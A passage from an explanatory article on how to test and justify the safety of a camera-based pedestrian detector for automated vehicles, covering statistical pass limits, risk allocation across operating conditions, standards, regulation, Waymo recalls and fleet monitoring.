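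The coverage set supports a much weaker claim about each condition. A pair of conditions that occurs in 60 encounters passes with two failures, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%. The set can expose a serious weakness on icy streets at night, but it can't show that the detector is as good there as elsewhere. For the rare cases, the limit is 1%, so each needs 630 encounters. The team can collect that many for a handful of cases but hardly for hundreds, so it has to choose the cases by risk, for instance with Hüger's risk-informed slice protocol.

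Requiring a pass on every set also makes a good detector more likely to fail overall. If it passes each of six sets with a probability of 95%, and the results are independent, it passes all six only 74% of the time. To raise this to 90%, the team has to design each test so that a good detector passes with a probability of about 98%. Otherwise a good detector will often fail a test by chance, and the team will be tempted to repeat the test until the detector passes.

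The sets must also stay separate, because adding hard scenes to the representative sample would distort its failure rate. Good results from simulated drives count in the detector's favour only after the paired checks described earlier.

### Concerns that need more than tests

Willers and colleagues list testing as a mitigation for only four of their nine concerns. The test setup above leaves six of the fourteen concerns on the 2024 list without a test set, and it covers shift over time only in part. The measures in this table come mainly from Willers and colleagues and from Abrecht and colleagues:

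| Safety concern | What tests contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited specifiability of the ODD | Random recordings may reveal properties that nobody listed | Recording in varied real conditions; regular revision of the ODD description |
| Leakage in development | A drop in performance on new streets reveals it | Rules for separating data by place and day, and a review of whether the team followed them |
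| Insufficient labelling quality | Disagreements with the network point to some wrong labels | Labelling guidelines and independent checks |
| Idiosyncrasies of model building | Comparing versions can show side effects | A written reason for each design decision, with evidence about its side effects |
| Incomprehensibility | Controlled changes show what affects the output | Methods that show which parts of an image were decisive; outputs that people can interpret |
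| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Tests find some unwanted behaviour | Joint work by system, safety and machine-learning engineers |
| Distributional shift over time | Old failures may recur in new data | Field monitoring and updates |

The two Bosch groups differ on how to address incomprehensibility. In 2020, Willers and colleagues listed only one type of remedy, methods that give a partial view into the network, such as maps of the image regions that influenced an output. They stressed that such methods can't replace a safety analysis and that developers first have to show the methods are trustworthy. The 2021 group thought test sets could help too, because controlled changes to an image let engineers study how the network behaves on a group of related inputs.

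Both views are compatible if the goal is modest. Moving a pedestrian through a scene can show that the detector misses pedestrians in front of dark hedges, which is useful even if nobody knows how the network computes its output. But the result applies only to the changes tested. A safety case should therefore not treat the network's incomprehensibility as solved, and should rely more on safeguards outside the network.

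One such safeguard is a safety cage, a separate mechanism that monitors the network and switches to a safe reaction when it detects a possible problem. Borg, Englund and colleagues recommended safety cages and simulated tests of the whole system in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), after a literature review and workshops with Swedish car-industry experts. Abrecht and colleagues also suggest sensor fusion, because a second sensor can compensate for brittleness and help estimate uncertainty. These safeguards need their own tests, because a safety cage that stopped the car at every shadow would make the car useless.

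### Where do the pass limits come from?

Willers and colleagues left open when a safety concern is sufficiently mitigated. They noted that developers often can't derive a threshold analytically, and recommended collecting experience and agreeing on thresholds in standards. Without a derivation, a team can choose a threshold that its current network already meets.

One way to derive a limit is to work backwards from the harm that society accepts. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles mentions an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours. Suppose the manufacturer reserves a tenth of this, 10⁻⁸ per hour, for pedestrians whom the camera network misses. The highest acceptable failure rate per encounter is then:

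p = accepted deaths per hour / (encounters per hour × share of camera failures that the other safeguards also miss × share of collisions that are fatal)

If the car has one encounter per hour, the other safeguards miss 1% of the camera network's failures, and one in ten collisions is fatal, then p = 10⁻⁸ / (1 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵. The camera network may therefore fail in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters. The representative sample supports only a claim of 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times too weak.

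The team could close this gap by collecting about 300,000 encounters without a failure, or by showing that the other safeguards miss only 1 in 10,000 of the camera's failures. The second option depends on how often sensors fail together, which is also hard to measure. In this example, passing the network's tests is far from sufficient. All the inputs to the calculation are guesses that a real safety case would have to justify.

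### Dividing the accepted risk over the ODD

*Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022), the proposal mentioned earlier for spreading tests according to risk, also breaks the acceptable risk down into numerical targets for the individual networks in the perception system. It divides the ODD into small areas, each called a μODD, and checks the targets in each one. The method is meant to determine how much coverage and confidence the tests need, and how these relate to safety integrity levels, which grade how rigorous the safety measures for a function must be.

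A simplified version for the pedestrian detector shows how such a division works. If a failure is equally dangerous everywhere, the limits must satisfy:

Σ wᵢ · pᵢ ≤ p

In this formula, wᵢ is the share of encounters in area i, pᵢ is the limit for that area, and p is the overall limit, here 1 in 1,000. The table compares two divisions. The number in brackets is how many failure-free encounters the team needs in each area for 95% confidence.

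| Area | Share of encounters | Same limit everywhere | Looser limits in rarer areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 1 in 1,000 (3,000) | 0.5 in 1,000 (6,000) |
| Night, street lighting | 18% | 1 in 1,000 (3,000) | 2 in 1,000 (1,500) |
| Night, no street lighting | 2% | 1 in 1,000 (3,000) | 12 in 1,000 (250) |
| Total | 100% | 9,000 encounters | 7,750 encounters |

Both divisions allow the same overall failure rate. The looser limits require less test data and may be the only ones a camera can meet in the dark, but they allow the detector to miss people on unlit streets 24 times as often as in daylight. People who live on such streets or work at night would bear much of the risk, and the formula doesn't measure whether that is fair. Abrecht and colleagues call for systems that do not systematically discriminate against groups of people. That is a good reason to set an upper limit on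 the failure rate in every area, however rare.

The division also increases the data needed. Testing the overall rate directly would take only 3,000 encounters without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that all three looser limits hold at once raises the total from 7,750 to about 10,600. With 100 equally common areas and the same limit in each, the team would need 300,000 encounters even for 95% confidence in each area separately. The 2022 proposal acknowledges that full coverage is not feasible.

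Any such division depends on several assumptions:

- The areas cover the whole ODD without overlapping. A condition that nobody listed has no limit and no tests.
- The team knows how common each area is, and the shares stay the same.
- The failure rate is similar throughout an area. If "night, no street lighting" includes both dry and flooded roads, one can hide the other.
- The team knows how often a failure in each area leads to harm, including how often the other safeguards fail there.

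The last assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Fog, for example, may degrade the lidar and the camera at the same time, so a single figure for the whole ODD would make its foggy parts look safer than they are.

A safety argument can avoid absolute risk figures by comparing the network with people, as Hu and colleagues did for altered images. This gives a limit that is easy to explain, but a camera network that recognises pedestrians as well as a person does may still need to do better if the car reacts less sensibly to doubtful cases. The argument can also require that each new version be no worse than the last one in any slice. That works for updates but not for the first release, and small permitted losses can add up. If each version may lose 0.2 percentage points of recall, ten updates could lower recall by 2 points without failing a test, so the team should also compare each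 version with a fixed reference.

### What do the standards and laws require?

ISO 21448, the standard on harm that occurs without a technical fault, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Abrecht and colleagues summarise the two clauses that matter most for test data. Clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor the system in operation to check their estimate of this risk and find new risks.

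In the test setup above, the coverage, rare-case and robustness sets mostly test known scenarios, while only random recordings can reveal unknown ones. Willers and colleagues likewise assign foreseeable problems to targeted tests and say that unknown problems can be found only by chance, in field data collected at random. A team that spends its whole budget on hard, hand-picked scenes therefore has little evidence for clause 11.

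ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Abrecht and colleagues say the concept of safety concerns helped inspire it. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers must specify, design, check and maintain a dataset much as they would other safety-related parts of the car. But neither document gives a maximum miss rate for pedestrians or a minimum number of test images, so the developer has to choose the domain model, the metric and the limits, and justify them in the safety case.

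Laws vary by region mainly in when someone outside the company examines the evidence. In the EU, fully automated vehicles need approval before they go on sale. The 2022 regulation requires a review of the safety concept, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reports from operation. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, and its requirements include detection range. UN members planned to vote in June 2026 on a wider regulation for automated driving systems.

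In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and press for recalls, as it still did with driverless taxis in November 2026. The regulator may therefore notice a weak safety case only after the cars have performed badly in traffic.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi drove into a flooded, impassable stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. The NHTSA report, quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), describes software that "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water".

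According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the cars could slow down after detecting the water but fail to stop. The perception software may have misjudged how deep the water was, or the planner may have reacted wrongly to a correct description. Neither article establishes which. If the cause was the depth estimate, a perception test that only checks whether the network labelled the water would have missed the problem. The label has to include whether the car can drive through the water.

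The case also shows why strong overall figures don't rule out a specific weakness. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's own data cover 170 million driverless miles and show its cars to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Even if that figure is right, it is little evidence of how the cars handle flooded roads. Regulators estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, since they all ran affected software. By contrast, one human driver's misjudgement doesn't mean that thousands of others would make the same one.

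Waymo restricted its cars in bad weather on the day of the incident and changed their maps. The full remedy was still in development in May. The restriction narrows the ODD until there is evidence for the excluded conditions. The next steps would be to add water depth to the domain model, search old recordings for similar scenes, and add both the incident and new recordings of flooded roads to the regression set. The new recordings are needed because a network can learn to handle one stored scene without getting better at judging water.

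### When a correction doesn't hold

Another Waymo case shows that a regression test needs a follow-up on the road. Regulators had documented Waymo taxis driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo stated that it had finished installing corrected software on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions.

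These counts don't prove that the correction was useless, because the period after it may have been longer, with more cars on the road and more attention from the public. Judging the correction requires the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after it. This is a good reason to log successful encounters as well as failures.

Closed motorway lanes also caused repeated trouble. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers a recall after taxis drove past signs closing a ramp. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 after cars had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The reports describe what the cars did, but they don't show whether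 perception was at fault. Testers can still use them as a list of scenes to record.

### How test evidence goes out of date

Test results describe one version of a network, with one camera, on the roads of one period, and all three change. The 2021 survey cites an analysis of Cityscapes in which performance varied with the seasons, probably because of softer light in the cloudy autumn. Willers and colleagues note that camera mounting positions vary between cars because of manufacturing tolerances, so a test with one perfectly mounted camera may not apply to the whole fleet.

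A team can use data from a fleet to check whether the failure rate has risen. Suppose the detector used to fail in 1 in 1,000 encounters. The team examines 10,000 new encounters and raises an alarm if it finds at least 16 failures. If the failure rate hasn't changed, there will be ten failures on average, and the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. If the rate has doubled, there will be 20 on average, and the chance of an alarm is 84%. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each with one encounter per hour, would collect the 10,000 encounters in ten hours.

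Failures are hard to notice because nobody labels what a fleet records. Some may be revealed by other signals, such as when the lidar detects a person whom the camera network missed, or when the car brakes unusually late. If such signals reveal only half of the failures, the same check needs 20,000 encounters, which is still feasible. But if that share changes, the failure count changes too, even though the network is no better or worse. If all sensors miss a person, the team learns of it only through a collision or a complaint, so it also needs people to search a random sample of the recordings.

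Willers and colleagues describe how new cases could get back into development. The car recognises an unusual input and sends it to a data centre, where engineers train and validate a new version of the network, then install it over the air or in a workshop. The network doesn't learn while the car is driving, because the car has too little computing power to validate the result and hardly anyone to supervise it. Willers and colleagues also recommend examining cases in which the network was right but very uncertain, since it may have been right by luck.

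For each new version of the network, the team must decide how much of the old evidence still counts. Recordings and labels usually remain usable if the camera is the same, so the team can run the new network on them overnight. The regression set can keep growing, but the team must regularly replace the representative sample with new recordings, because repeated use makes its results look too good. In the example, each replacement takes another 6,300 hours of driving, which limits how often the team can renew its main claim with valid evidence.

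### Two German projects

The German research project KI Absicherung ("Safe AI for Automated Driving"), which helped fund the Bosch papers of 2020 and 2021, tried to build a complete argument of this kind. According to Abrecht and colleagues, its members used the safety concerns to organise the argument and develop mitigation methods. The results include a survey of practical methods for data, training and testing, and a published safety argument that covers the concerns and their mitigations one by one.

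A later project, Safe AI Engineering, extends this work to the whole life of an AI function, including its operation. It began in 2025 and is due to run until 2028. Neither the survey nor the published argument can provide evidence from the road, such as whether detectors that pass this kind of review are involved in fewer accidents.

### Complete on paper

When a table links every concern to a test set, reviewers may just check that every cell is filled, so a team can satisfy them with a weak test for each concern. Abrecht and colleagues touch on this problem when they ask whether a measurement targets its intended concern. For example, a robustness set with only brightness changes would fill the cell for brittleness but would not show how the network performs in fog.

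A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe. A perception team whose detector already performs well in daily tests could easily make the same assumption.

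People outside the team need a written safety argument to find a weak test, but the argument helps only if someone with enough time and independence looks for one. A reviewer will probably learn more by asking what evidence would have stopped the release than by counting how many safety concerns the tests cover.

A team could also test the safety argument using an approach similar to mutation testing. It would train several detectors with known weaknesses, for example one without night images and one without images of wheelchair users, and submit them to the reviewers under neutral names along with the real candidate. If the reviewers approve the detector trained without wheelchair users, the rare-case set or its pass rule is inadequate.
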